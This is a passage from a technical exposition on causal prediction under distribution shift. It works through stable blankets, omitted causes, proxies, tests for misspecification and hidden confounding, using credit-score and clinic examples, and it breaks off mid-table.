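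*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) reports that companies began to exploit this in 2007. For a fee, they found a stranger with a good account who would add the customer as an authorised user, but the customer received no card or account number. Kühne and colleagues treat this as an intervention in which someone who wants a higher score changes a covariate that predicts repayment without changing their repayment behaviour.

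Avery and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated the possible gain using 232,467 credit records and a scoring model they built to resemble commercial ones. They added one old account with a high limit and a perfect payment history to each record. Scores rose by an average of 6.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and by 22.4 points for people whose oldest account was less than two years old. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to near-prime, and more than a third of near-prime borrowers reached prime. Because the simulation used a deliberately attractive account, these figures indicate what borrowers could gain rather than what they typically gained.

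The economists then rebuilt the model without any authorised-user accounts. A standard measure of how well the score separates good borrowers from bad ones fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. Dropping the disturbed covariate therefore barely reduced accuracy for the population as a whole. It reduced accuracy more for people with few accounts or short histories, whose records contain little else to predict from. These people could also gain most from renting an account.

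FICO, the company behind the best-known credit score, first announced that it would exclude these accounts. Kühne and colleagues report that it gave them less weight instead, after warnings that exclusion might break the federal rule. Like the small coefficient on the cough score, the lower weight keeps part of the information and limits the exposure.

An authorised-user account isn't strictly an effect of later repayment. Avery and colleagues suggest that it can predict repayment because the user and the holder may depend on each other financially. Strangers who rent an account have no such tie. The case still fits because the danger is that people can change the covariate without changing the outcome.

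### Knowing which effects someone will disturb

The advantage of the stable blanket depends on correctly identifying which children of the outcome might be shifted. Leaving out a cough score that nobody would have disturbed raises the clinic's error from 0.5 to 1, but including a score that someone later shifts can add error without limit.

A clinic that cares about average rather than worst-case error can weigh these errors by their probabilities. Suppose a new questionnaire that moves every score by 4 points, up or down with equal chance, arrives with probability p. The average error of (X + Z)/2 is 0.5 + 4p. When p is below 1/8, this is lower than the error from ignoring the cough. At p = 1/8, a cough coefficient of 1/4 would give an average error of 0.75, although the error would be 1.63 if the new questionnaire arrived. This calculation is only as accurate as the clinic's guesses about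 p and the size of the shift.

To find the stable blanket, the analyst has to know which children interventions can reach, but usually not what the interventions will be. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket stays the same even if followers make a disturbed child depend on additional covariates, provided that these are not forbidden descendants, the outcome isn't a new input, and no causal loop arises. These conditions are realistic for someone who edits an application before submitting it, but less so for someone who changes one answer, watches how the system reacts and then changes another. In the latter case, the stable blanket that the analyst read off the training graph may no longer be invariant.

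Without a graph, the analyst has to infer from training data which children are stable. According to Pfister and colleagues, this requires that any dependence between the interventions and the outcome that remains after accounting for a set of covariates show up as a difference between the observed environments. If no training hospital has ever changed the questionnaire, the data show no such difference, and the analyst can recognize the risk of including the cough score only from outside knowledge about how hospitals collect it.

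Sometimes a single covariate contains both stable and unstable effects. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a model that screens photographs of the retina for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. The photograph is an effect of the disease, so a model restricted to causes of the disease would have no input. The model's performance varied considerably across the 11 clinics in Thailand that used it, possibly because of room lighting, worn cameras or inconsistent use of eye drops. Damaged blood vessels in the photograph are a sign of the disease at every clinic, whereas brightness depends more on the room than on the disease. The analyst therefore has to separate the stable features of the photograph from the unstable ones.

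A predictor that uses a stable effect can also go wrong when the outcome becomes more or less common for reasons that the covariates don't capture. Suppose damaged vessels appear in 90% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it. If 10% of patients have the disease, someone with damaged vessels has it with a probability of 67%. If only 1% have it and the other two rates stay the same, the probability is 15%, but a predictor fitted to the first population would still give 67%. The guarantees for the stable blanket don't cover this case, because they assume that the outcome's own equation and noise stay the same.

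An analyst who can collect data in the new setting may not have to discard disturbed effects. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proposes a method that relearns how to use them without observing any new outcomes. The method uses predictions from the stable features as provisional labels, fits the unstable features to these labels, and corrects for the labels' errors. With enough unlabelled data, this gives the best classifier for the new setting that combines the two kinds of features, even if the stable features predict only slightly better than chance. The proof requires the stable and unstable features to be independent given the outcome.

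The clinic can do something similar because smoking still predicts lung damage as before. If cough scores at a new hospital are 4 points higher than expected from smoking, the clinic can subtract 4 and return to an error of 0.5. If the relation between damage and coughing has reversed, heavier smokers will cough less in the new data, and the clinic can switch to (X − Z)/2, which also has an error of 0.5. Both corrections fail if smoking irritates the throat directly and the new questionnaire measures this irritation. The clinic would then mistake this effect of smoking for a change in how coughing reflects lung damage.

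## What is lost when a true cause is left out?

Leaving out a true cause raises the error from the start, because the analyst has to treat part of the outcome's equation as noise. Whether the error grows further when conditions change depends on how the missing cause relates to the measured ones. By contrast, including an effect of the outcome as a predictor lowers the training error but may raise the error later.

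Suppose lung damage has two causes,

Y = X1 + X2 + ε,

where X1 is smoking, with variance 1, and ε has variance 1 and is independent of both causes. A clinic that measured both causes would have an expected squared error of 1 under any intervention on either. This clinic measures only smoking.

### Three places for the missing cause

X2 could be air pollution near the patient's home, with variance 1 and no connection to smoking. Least squares on smoking alone still returns the coefficient 1. Its error is X2 + ε, so the risk is 2 instead of 1. A tobacco tax leaves the risk at 2, because neither part of the error depends on smoking. If pollution rises by s for everyone, the prediction doesn't change and the risk becomes 2 + s². If instead the standard deviation of pollution rises to 2 and the average stays the same, the risk is 5.

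X2 could instead be inflammation of the airways, which smoking causes: X2 = X1 + N, where N is independent noise with variance 1. Then Y = 2X1 + N + ε, and least squares returns 2, the total effect of smoking, half of it direct and half through inflammation. The risk is again 2 and doesn't change when smoking shifts, because inflammation shifts with it. The predictor X1, which uses the causal coefficient of 1, does worse because it ignores the effect through inflammation. Its risk is 3 + t² when smoking shifts by t.

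The coefficient 2 is right only while smoking inflames the airways as it did in training. If a new drug cuts that link, so that X2 = N, the prediction 2X1 is too large by X1, and the risk rises to 3, or to 3 + t² if smoking has also shifted by t. A drug that weakens the link by a fraction d gives a risk of 2 + d²(1 + t²). The clinic could not detect the drug from its smoking records, since the drug changes neither smoking nor the way smoking and inflammation damage the lungs.

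Finally, X2 could also cause smoking, as in the earlier example of occupation. X2 is then a hidden confounder and biases the coefficient of smoking.

### When the measured causes stay invariant

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give a formula that explains when an omission destroys invariance. In environment e, the distribution of the outcome given the measured cause is

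P_e(Y | X1) = ∫ P(Y | X1, X2) P_e(X2 | X1) dX2.

The first factor under the integral comes from the outcome's own equation and is the same everywhere. The second factor is the distribution of the missing cause among patients who smoke the same amount. If this distribution is also the same everywhere, smoking alone is an invariant set, and the minimax theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues applies to it. Under a tobacco tax, the distribution stays the same whether the missing cause is pollution or inflammation.

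A predictor's risk can stay constant even when invariance fails. Suppose heavy smokers in a new region tend to live where the air is worse, so smoking and pollution have a correlation of 0.6. The second factor has changed, but the predictor X1 still has the error X2 + ε and a risk of 2. It is no longer the best predictor from smoking, since a refitted regression would use the coefficient 1.6 and have a risk of 1.64.

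An analyst who knows that a cause is missing should ask whether that cause, or its relationship to the measured causes, is likely to change. If neither changes, leaving the cause out makes the predictor less accurate but no more sensitive to shifts in the measured covariates.

### Using a proxy

Another covariate may carry information about the missing cause. Suppose patients rate the pollution near their homes, and the rating is M = X2 + V, where V is independent noise with variance 1. Least squares then gives the predictor X1 + M/2, with a risk of 1.5. Including the rating also makes the risk increase less when pollution itself changes. If pollution rises by s, the risk is 1.5 + s²/4, compared with 2 + s² without the rating.

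Using the proxy, like using an effect of the outcome, exposes the predictor to shifts in that variable. If a new rating form adds t to every answer, the risk becomes 1.5 + t²/4, which is higher than the risk of ignoring the rating once t exceeds 1.4. Zuo and Wang simulate a similar system and find the same trade-off. Their method learns from several training environments when to use such a proxy, based on features of the covariates such as variances and correlations. It can then select covariates for a new environment without any outcome data from that environment.

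They also prove that this can't always work. If the average rating rises by 4, the covariates look the same whether the air has become worse or the form has changed. If the air is worse, the clinic should keep the rating, which gives a risk of 5.5 instead of 18. If the form has changed, it should drop the rating, which gives a risk of 2 instead of 5.5.

### Testing the coefficients one at a time

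If pollution or inflammation is missing, the residuals of the regression on smoking are independent of smoking, so no test for dependence can detect either omission. If occupation is missing, the omission may be easier to detect, because under hidden confounding the residuals can still depend on the covariates even though least squares makes them uncorrelated.

Schultheiss, Bühlmann and Yuan (2022), in *Higher-order least squares*, base a test on this dependence. For a single covariate with mean zero, they compare two coefficients:

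ordinary: E[XY] / E[X²],  higher-order: E[X³Y] / E[X⁴].

The higher-order coefficient comes from a weighted regression in which each patient's weight is X², so patients with extreme values of X count for more. If Y is a constant times X plus independent noise, the weights make no difference and both coefficients equal that constant.

Suppose half the patients work in a dusty trade (X2 = 1) and the rest do not (X2 = −1), and smoking is X1 = X2 + N, where N is normal noise with variance 1. The ordinary coefficient is then 1.5 and the higher-order one is 1.4. The causal coefficient is 1, so both are wrong, but the difference between them shows that there is a problem. If X2 were normal as well, both coefficients would be 1.5, and no test could distinguish the data from those of a system without a confounder in which smoking has a coefficient of 1.5.

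With several covariates, the analyst removes from one covariate and from the outcome whatever the other covariates predict linearly, then compares the ordinary and higher-order coefficients on what remains. Repeating this for each covariate gives a separate p-value for each coefficient. Schultheiss and colleagues prove that, in a linear structural causal model, if a covariate is outside the Markov blanket of every hidden variable, its two coefficients are equal and give the correct causal effect. Leaving out a cause can therefore make some coefficients wrong without affecting others.

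One simulation used seven variables, of which only X3 affects the outcome, and left X3 out of the regression. Its child X4 and that child's other parent X2 then receive biased coefficients, while the other four covariates correctly receive zero. With 1,000 observations, the test flagged X4 in 91.5% of 200 runs but X2 in only 3%. Flagging X2 in 89% of runs took 100,000 observations. Even with the best threshold, the method sorted all six covariates correctly in only 19% of runs with 10,000 observations and 87% with 100,000. Smaller samples were still useful because X4, which was easier to detect, carried two thirds of the total bias.

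When a coefficient fails the test, the failure alone doesn't identify the mistake. If the covariates include an effect of the outcome, every cause normally fails along with it, and a curved relation can also produce failures. A coefficient that passes can still be unreliable. In the inflammation example, smoking passes with its total effect of 2, but this coefficient no longer holds once the drug cuts the link.

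Schultheiss and colleagues also tested a published network of 17 causal links between proteins and related molecules in cells, using data from eight experimental conditions. Every link passed in at least one condition. Seven links passed in all eight, but none of the seven had a significant coefficient in any condition, so these passes are not evidence of a causal effect. Several strong links passed in some conditions and failed in others, which the researchers take as a sign that the experiments changed more than the variables they targeted.

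The ordinary and higher-order coefficients can also agree by coincidence. If X2 and N are both uniform with variance 1, both coefficients are 1.5 despite the confounding. Nath and Yuan (2026), in *Linear Regression Beyond Covariance*, propose a method that detects the omission in this case. Since Y = 2X2 + N + ε, the part of smoking that comes from occupation has a slope of 2 and the rest has a slope of 1. Least squares averages the two slopes, weighted by variance. Nath and Yuan recover both from fourth-order cumulants, which are combinations of averages of products of up to four variables and are zero for normal data. With k copies of Y and 4 − k copies of X1, the cumulant is

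z_k = κ(X2)·2^k + κ(N)·1^k,

where κ is the fourth-order cumulant of a single variable. The values for k = 0 to 3 determine a quadratic equation, here t² − 3t + 2 = 0, whose solutions are the slopes 1 and 2.

The equation doesn't show which slope is causal, so the clinic would know that 1.5 is off by 0.5 but not in which direction. The method needs both parts of smoking to be non-normal, so it would yield only one slope in the example with two trades and normal noise. To detect a difference between slopes that is half as large, the analyst needs about 16 times as many observations. The interpretation also assumes a single hidden cause, because a model with four slopes can reproduce any set of fourth-order cumulants.

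### Curved relations

Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2024), in *Assessing the overall and partial causal well-specification of nonlinear additive noise models*, extend the coefficient-by-coefficient test to nonlinear relations. They call a covariate's effect *causally well-specified* if the covariate is independent of the outcome's hidden causes given the other covariates, and does not interact with those hidden causes in the outcome's equation. For example, X does not interact with a hidden cause H in Y = sin(X) + sin(H), but it does in Y = sin(X + H). If both conditions hold, changing the covariate while everything else stays fixed changes the outcome by exactly the difference between the predictions at the new and old values, at least within the range of the training data.

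To test this, they fit a flexible regression on half the data and check which covariates help explain the residuals in the other half, repeating this over many random splits. If the whole model fails a test of independence, they trust only the covariates that the procedure selects clearly less often than the others.

A simulation study applied the method to every possible set of three covariates in a small nonlinear system. With 100 observations, the overall test accepted about a third of the wrong models. With large samples, the method rarely classed an unsound covariate as sound, but it often missed a sound one when a set contained two. It also rejected correct models too often, because small errors in the fitted curve make the residuals depend on the covariates.

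A check on gene activity data applied the method to 10,691 untreated cells and compared the results with separate experiments that suppressed single genes. In four of six cases, the method accepted exactly the genes that the experiments supported. In one it accepted none, and in another it apparently accepted some wrongly. One target gene had three predictors, and the method rejected the one that both affected the target and was affected by it. When the experimenters suppressed that predictor, the regression's average error was about 12% of the target's normal activity, compared with 5% and 8% for the other two. Most of the cells with a suppressed gene lay outside the range of the training data, so part of these errors may come from extrapolation.

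Such a test can help repair a predictor. Schultheiss and Bühlmann point out that the part of the prediction from well-specified covariates stays the same when the distribution of the hidden causes shifts. An analyst can estimate that part from a large training set, then refit only the rest using a few outcomes from the new setting.

### What residuals reveal about an unmeasured cause

The residuals can reveal the coefficient of a cause even if nobody has measured that cause together with the outcome. If air pollution has an unknown coefficient a, the residuals of the regression on smoking are aX2 + ε, with X2 measured from its average. Their variance, a² + Var(ε), doesn't determine a alone, because the clinic doesn't know how much of it is noise.

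The average cube of the residuals, which measures how lopsided they are, is more informative. If ε is symmetric, it adds nothing to this average, which then equals a³E[X2³]. Suppose a regional survey shows that E[X2³] = 2 because a few people live with very bad air. If the clinic's residuals also have an average cube of 2, then a = 1. A hospital that records pollution can add it to the prediction and lower the risk to 1. A hospital that knows only that average pollution has risen by s can add s to every prediction, which lowers the risk from 2 + s² to 2.

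*Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) develops this idea for two laboratories. Lab A records lifestyle, a blood test and a disease. Lab B records the blood test and genetic data but not the disease, which it wants to predict. The two labs' best predictors must agree once each lab averages over the variable the other lacks. Guo and colleagues prove that this requirement is not enough, because predictors that satisfy it can differ by any amount.

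Lab A's residuals provide the missing information. For independent causes X1, X2 and X3, of which X3 is the one that Lab A lacks, the average cube of the residuals at given values of X1 and X2 is approximately

(effect of one unit of X3 at those values)³ × E[(X3 − mean)³] + E[ε³].

With symmetric noise, the last term is zero. The formula is then exact if the outcome depends linearly on X3, even when the slope varies with the other causes. One neural network learns Lab A's predictions and another learns the effect of X3 from the cubed residuals. Lab B combines the two and averages over lifestyle, which it doesn't observe.

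In simulations, this method came close to a predictor trained on Lab B's variables together with the outcome. The table shows mean squared errors.

| Outcome's equation | Trained with outcomes | Residual method | Ignoring X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| With products of causes | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| With products and squares | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.75 |

Each row averages over only five random functions, and the errors varied widely. In a separate simulation where the missing cause had by far the largest coefficient, the residual method beat a predictor trained on Lab B's own outcomes when Lab B had fewer than about 100 of them.

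The residual method depends heavily on its assumptions. With skewed noise, its error in the linear case was 0.91, hardly better than the 0.93 from ignoring X3. If the missing cause is symmetric, its average cube is zero and the residuals contain no information about its effect. In a test on car fuel consumption data, with weight as the missing cause, the method lowered the error from 1.46 to 1.09. The test used a small data set enlarged to 232 rows by resampling, so it is weak evidence for larger problems.

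*Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (2024) checks causal graphs by predicting how two variables depend on each other. An algorithm infers the graph from data in which the two variables never appear together, and the researchers compare the dependence the graph implies with the real one.

When the data can't reveal a missing cause, an analyst can still bound how much leaving it out could hurt predictions. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives such a worst-case bound for language models. In its experiments, evaluations that ignored unobserved variables overestimated performance on new data. Training against the bound led to better performance on new data than standard methods that assume no variable is missing.

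## What does a hidden common cause do to regression on the causal parents?

An unmeasured cause of the outcome that also affects one of the measured causes is a hidden confounder. When there is one, least squares usually gives wrong coefficients, even if the analyst regresses on exactly the observed parents of the outcome. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust, 2026) counts the absence of hidden confounders among the restrictive assumptions behind the idea that causal predictors stay stable across environments.

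*Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from air travel. A large conference increases demand for flights, and the airline's pricing algorithm raises fares in response. An analyst who doesn't know about the conference sees high fares together with high sales, and a regression suggests that raising fares sells more tickets.

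### The bias formula

Let X be the only observed parent of Y, and let ξ stand for everything else in the outcome's equation, both hidden causes and noise:

Y = βX + ξ.

With all variables measured from their averages, least squares returns Cov(X, Y)/Var(X). Substituting the equation for Y gives

least-squares coefficient = β + Cov(X, ξ)/Var(X).

The second term is the bias. It doesn't shrink as the sample grows, because it is already the value for unlimited data.

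Suppose each extra unit of fare lowers sales by 1, and each unit of hidden demand H raises the fare by 1 and directly raises sales by 3. The fare also varies for unrelated reasons, and H and this unrelated variation each have variance 1. Least squares then has a bias of 1.5, so it estimates the effect of fare on sales as 0.5 instead of −1.

As long as the airline keeps its pricing rule, 0.5 is the better coefficient for predicting sales, because a high fare is a sign of high demand. If the airline adds t to every fare for an unrelated reason, predicted sales rise by 0.5t while actual sales fall by t. This adds 2.25t² to the expected squared error.

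### Smoking, dust and cigarette prices

The small system in which Rothenhäusler and colleagues compare the risks of several predictors has these equations:

X = A + H + ε_X,  Y = X + 2H + ε_Y.

A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. In the clinic, X could be smoking, Y lung damage, and H exposure to dust at work, which the clinic does not record. A could be the patient's region, where cigarettes are either cheap (A = 1) or expensive (A = −1).

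The region is an *anchor variable*, meaning that it is observed, is not caused by any variable in the system, and makes the training data heterogeneous. It is also an *instrument*, because it affects lung damage only through smoking and is unrelated to dust.

The hidden part of the outcome is ξ = 2H + ε_Y, with variance 5. Its covariance with smoking is 2, and smoking has variance 3, so least squares returns 1 + 2/3 = 5/3 instead of the causal coefficient, 1.

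Suppose the clinic now uses its predictor in a new region, where cigarette prices shift everyone's smoking by t, so that X = t + H + ε_X. The prediction error for a coefficient b is

(1 − b)t + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)ε_X + ε_Y.

With b = 5/3, the expected squared error is 29/9 + 4t²/9, or about 3.22 + 0.44t². With b = 1, the error doesn't depend on smoking, so the expected squared error is 5 for every t. The two are equal at the break-even shift, t = 2.

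### Several predictors

If the clinic adds the region to the regression to correct the bias, the bias in the coefficient of smoking rises from 2/3 to 1. Least squares on both variables gives 2X − A. Within a region, dust accounts for half of the variance in smoking instead of a third, which makes smoking a better indicator of dust. The region gets a coefficient of −1, although it has no direct effect on lung damage. The expected squared error on the training distribution nevertheless falls from 3.67 to 3.

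Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, give the bias for any number of predictors:

bias = Cov(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, H)δ,

where δ contains the coefficients of the hidden confounders in the outcome's equation. These biases are the coefficients of the best linear guess of the confounders' contribution from the observed predictors. A confounder can therefore bias the coefficient of a predictor that it does not affect, as it did for the region.

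They also show that the bias becomes small if one confounder H affects many predictors. Suppose H has variance 1 and a coefficient of 2 in the outcome's equation, and each of p predictors equals H plus its own noise of variance 1. Each predictor's regression coefficient is then off by 2/(p + 1), which is 1 for a single predictor and 0.02 for 99 predictors.

Small biases can still produce a large error when the predictors shift together. If all 99 predictors rise by t, the biases add up and the prediction is off by 1.98t. With outcome noise of variance 1, the break-even shift is about 1 when all the predictors move together and about 99 when only one moves. Least squares averages the predictors to estimate H, and a common shift looks the same as a change in H.

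Bühlmann and Ćevid describe a way to reduce the bias further when there are at least as many predictors as observations. Before fitting a sparse regression, they shrink the variation of the data in the directions where it is largest, because a widespread confounder acts mainly along them. Under further technical conditions, the estimates then approach the causal coefficients as fast as they would without confounding.

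### Interventions that cut the link or keep it

The effect of an intervention depends on what it does to the link between the predictor and the hidden confounder. If a linear predictor's coefficient differs from the causal one by d, the three-term split of the risk by Christiansen and colleagues becomes

risk = Var(ξ) + d²E[X²] − 2dE[Xξ].

The last term is the benefit of using X to predict the hidden part. For least squares in the clinic, d = 2/3, and the risks are as follows.

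| Change in smoking | E[X²] | E[Xξ] | Least squares | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 3.67 | 5 |
| Shift of 2 in place of the regional difference | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Shift of 4 in place of the regional difference | 18 | 2 | 10.33 | 5 |
| Random assignment, same distribution of smoking | 3 | 0 | 6.33 | 5 |
| Dust now lowers smoking as much as it used to raise it | 3 | −2 | 9 | 5 |

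The last row might describe a successful campaign against smoking in dusty trades. In the last two rows, smoking has the same distribution as in training, so the clinic could not detect the change from its smoking records.

Suppose there is one predictor X, measured from its training average, and E[Xξ] keeps its training value. Least squares then predicts better than the causal coefficient until E[X²] reaches twice its training value. This threshold doesn't depend on the strength of the confounding, but stronger confounding increases both the advantage of least squares below the threshold and its disadvantage above it.

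Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention *confounding-removing* if it makes the predictors independent of the hidden confounders. They call it *confounding-preserving* if the confounders enter the new equation for the predictors only through the same term as before, which here is H + ε_X. A shift preserves the confounding because it adds an amount without changing this term. Random assignment is both confounding-removing and confounding-preserving because it drops the whole term. An intervention that deletes H but keeps ε_X removes the confounding without preserving it in this sense, and the campaign in the last row does neither.

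The causal function is minimax if the test set contains at least one confounding-removing intervention. Under that intervention, the last term of the risk vanishes, so no predictor has a risk below Var(ξ). The causal function's risk equals Var(ξ) under every intervention on the predictors.

The result does not depend on the probability of the intervention that removes the confounding. If random assignment happens with probability p and nothing changes otherwise, the average risk of least squares is 3.67 + 2.67p, which is below 5 when p is less than one half. An analyst who cares about average error could reasonably keep the least-squares coefficient if random assignment is unlikely.

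No clinic could assign smoking at random, but trials do assign treatments at random. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) points out that randomising a treatment removes confounding by design. Randomising which doctors may use a prediction model does not remove confounding, because the doctors still choose each patient's treatment, perhaps for reasons that nobody records.

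### When the mix of patients changes

A hospital may see more heavy smokers because different patients come to it, even though no one's smoking habits have changed. Yang and colleagues study changes that give some patients more weight according to their covariates, without changing the distribution of the outcome given the covariates. They note that hidden confounding doesn't affect their robustness guarantee against such changes, although it can prevent their method from finding the causal function.

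In the smoking example, the ranking of the two predictors can reverse. Suppose A is normal with variance 1, so that 5X/3 is exactly the best prediction from smoking. If the hospital selects patients by how much they smoke, the heavy smokers still have higher dust exposure. The risk of least squares stays at 3.67 for any mix of patients, while the causal predictor's risk is 3.67 + 0.44E[X²], which is 11.67 at E[X²] = 18. A price change that produced the same E[X²] would give a risk of 10.33 for least squares and 5 for the causal predictor.

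The causal predictor's guarantee doesn't cover selection, because selecting patients by smoking also changes the distribution of the hidden cause.

### Hidden confounding in real data

Data from a job-training programme in the United States in the 1970s can be used to compare a confounded coefficient with the result of a randomised trial. Robert LaLonde first made this comparison in 1986, and *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reanalyses the data. In the subset of men that researchers use most often, the trial found that training raised yearly earnings by $1,794. Comparing the trainees with men from two national surveys instead gives differences of −$8,497 and −$15,204. Participation is a true cause of earnings, but its coefficient has the wrong sign because the programme recruited men with very poor job prospects.

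The records capture much of this confounding. After adjusting for ten background variables, including earlier earnings, every method Imbens and Xu tried gave a positive estimate with the first survey, and several came close to the trial's result. This agreement could easily mislead an analyst. In a placebo test, they used the remaining background variables to estimate the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before the training took place. The true effect is zero, but every method gave a large negative estimate with either survey.

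The bias in the placebo test may come from 1975 earnings and employment, which the test had to leave out of the adjustment, or from something unmeasured, such as perseverance. The test therefore does not prove that a hidden confounder remains in the main analysis. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks earnings for 1974, most of the modern estimates are negative, whereas the trial found a gain of $886.

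*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) argues that hidden confounding is common in the tabular data sets used to test robust prediction. In eight such data sets, the paper finds that the covariates, the outcome and the relation between them all differed between environments, as one would expect if a hidden common cause had shifted. This evidence is indirect, since a change in the outcome's own equation together with a change in the covariates could produce the same pattern. The reported sizes are also doubtful, because for seven of the data sets the estimated shift in the outcome given the covariates is between 1.88 and 2.13 on an information scale where a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 1 bit.

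### How far a better predictor can be from the causal one

When all the test interventions are bounded shifts, the causal function generally isn't minimax. If smoking shifts by at most 1, least squares is minimax in the clinic, with a worst-case risk of 3.67. Rothenhäusler and colleagues explain that this is because the clinic's training data already contain shifts of that size, from the two regions. For larger bounds, the minimax coefficient lies between 1 and 5/3.

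Christiansen and colleagues' bound from the discussion of unbounded shifts also applies here. If a function does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most 4Var(ξ) under every intervention in the set.

The causal function's error is the hidden part ξ. A competing predictor can reduce this error by adding an estimate of part of ξ to the causal function's prediction. Adding exactly ξ brings the error to zero. Adding 2ξ makes the error −ξ, which is as large as the causal function's, and adding a larger multiple makes it worse. The mean square of 2ξ is 4Var(ξ), so the bound is the point beyond which even a predictor that has perfect information about ξ does worse than the causal function.

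In the clinic the bound is 20, so the two predictions can differ by at most about 4.5 in root mean square. For shifts of up to 1, the bound allows coefficients between −1.6 and 3.6, but only those between 1 and 2.33 do at least as well as the causal one. The bound is loose because smoking has a correlation of only 0.52 with the hidden part, so a predictor based on smoking can't estimate ξ well.

A large bound is not a sign of strong confounding, because ξ includes ordinary noise. A noisy outcome has a large bound even without a confounder, although in that case no other function can match the causal one.

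### When the analyst misjudges the interventions

A predictor that is minimax over a limited set of interventions can do worse than the causal function outside that set. Including too many interventions is safer. Christiansen and colleagues prove that even if the set includes interventions that can't happen, the minimax predictor does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case over those that can. This is because removing interventions from the set can't raise the predictor's worst-case risk, and the causal function's risk is the same under all of them.

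A clinic that expects shifts of at most 1 would choose the coefficient 5/3. If smoking shifts by 4 instead, this coefficient has a risk of 10.33, compared with 5 for the causal coefficient, and the gap grows without limit as the shift grows. A clinic that allows for shifts of up to 4 would choose 10/9, which has a worst-case risk of 4.78 over those shifts and a lower risk than the causal coefficient up to a shift of 5.8. But if no shift occurs, the risk of 10/9 is 4.58, while least squares would have had a risk of 3.22.

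The clinic may also be wrong about the kind of intervention. If smoking is assigned at random with its training distribution, the coefficient 10/9 has a risk of 5.04, compared with 6.33 for least squares. Its risk is lower because it is closer to the causal coefficient, even though the clinic didn't plan for this change.

### What the training data cannot settle

Even an analyst who knows the set of interventions may be unable to find the minimax predictor. The earlier example from Christiansen and colleagues, in which the scale of the hidden confounder is unknown, has these equations:

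X = γA + H/s + ε_X,  Y = βX + H/s + ε_Y.

H has standard deviation s, so H/s has standard deviation 1 and the observed data look the same for every s. For example, X could be the dose of a drug and H the patient's frailty, which doctors can see but do not record. If a new rule sets the dose equal to the frailty, X = H, then the doses have standard deviation s.

If ε_Y has variance 1, the causal coefficient β has a risk of 2 under the new rule. The coefficient β + 1/s has a risk of only 1, because it uses the dose to recover the patient's frailty exactly. An analyst who guesses that s = 2 would choose β + 0.5, whose risk is

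(1 − s/2)² + 1.

If the guess is right, the risk is 1. If s is really 10, the risk is 17, and if s is 100, it is 2,402. Every coefficient other than β has this problem. The causal coefficient's risk is never more than 1 above the best achievable risk, but the coefficient isn't minimax for any s. So no single predictor is close to minimax in all the systems that fit the data, even if the anchor variable A reveals β exactly and the sample is unlimited.

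Confounding-preserving interventions avoid this problem if the analyst can learn the causal function. In the smoking example, average smoking and average lung damage both differ by 2 between the regions, so the causal coefficient is 2/2 = 1. Subtracting X from Y then gives the hidden part ξ for each patient, and subtracting the regional average from X gives H + ε_X. A shift in smoking leaves the joint distribution of these two terms unchanged, so the clinic can calculate the risk of any predictor under any shift without measuring dust. Christiansen and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear functions when the interventions keep the predictors within their training range.

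The clinic could not do this calculation without the regional data. If all the variables are normally distributed, a system with a causal coefficient of 5/3 and no confounder fits the records of smoking and lung damage just as well. In that system, least squares would be safe under every shift in smoking.

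## What if the shift acts on the hidden causes themselves?

In the smoking example, the causal coefficient has a constant risk of 5 when something changes smoking directly. Suppose instead that the clinic moves to a region where cigarette prices are average (A = 0) but everyone's dust exposure is s units higher. The prediction error for a coefficient b contains the term (3 − b)H. Since H now has mean s, the shift adds (3 − b)²s² to the risk. The table compares this with a direct shift of t in smoking.

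| Coefficient | Smoking shifts by t | Dust shifts by s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (causal) | 5 | 5 + 4s² |
| 5/3 (least squares) | 3.22 + 0.44t² | 3.22 + 1.78s² |
| 2 (least squares within a region) | 3 + t² | 3 + s² |
| 3 | 5 + 4t² | 5 |

Under a dust shift, the causal coefficient is worse than least squares at every s, and only the coefficient 3 has a constant risk. One more unit of dust raises lung damage by 2 directly, and by another 1 because it makes patients smoke one unit more. Damage therefore rises by 3 for each extra unit of smoking, but the causal coefficient predicts a rise of only 1 because it doesn't account for heavy smoking being a sign of dust.

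Least squares uses part of this information. With one predictor and one confounder, it is less exposed to the confounder than the causal coefficient is. The reduction, here a third, equals the share of the predictor's training variance that comes from the confounder. Least squares therefore always predicts better than the causal coefficient when only the confounder shifts.

*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) describes the two extremes in a similar system. The causal coefficient predicts best if an intervention fixes the hidden variable at its average. As the hidden variable's variance grows without limit, the best coefficient approaches the one that makes the error independent of that variable, which is 3 in the clinic.

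### An anchor that moves the hidden cause

Rothenhäusler and colleagues compared four predictors under shifts in a hidden confounder, in a simulated system with a causal coefficient of 1. The causal coefficient did worst at every shift size. For small shifts, the best predictors were least squares and a regression that first removes the differences between environments. For medium and large shifts, the best was anchor regression, which minimises the squared error but gives extra weight (here, a factor of five) to the part that the anchor variable predicts.

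The ranking in the clinic example is similar if the two training regions differ in dust instead of cigarette prices. Suppose average dust exposure is 1 unit above the mean in one region and 1 unit below it in the other. The table shows which predictor has the lowest risk when a new region's average exposure differs from the mean by s.

| Method | Coefficient | Risk | Lowest risk when s is |
|---|---|---|---|
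| Regression within regions | 2 | 3 + s² | below 0.63 |
| Least squares | 2.33 | 3.22 + 0.44s² | 0.63 to 1.48 |
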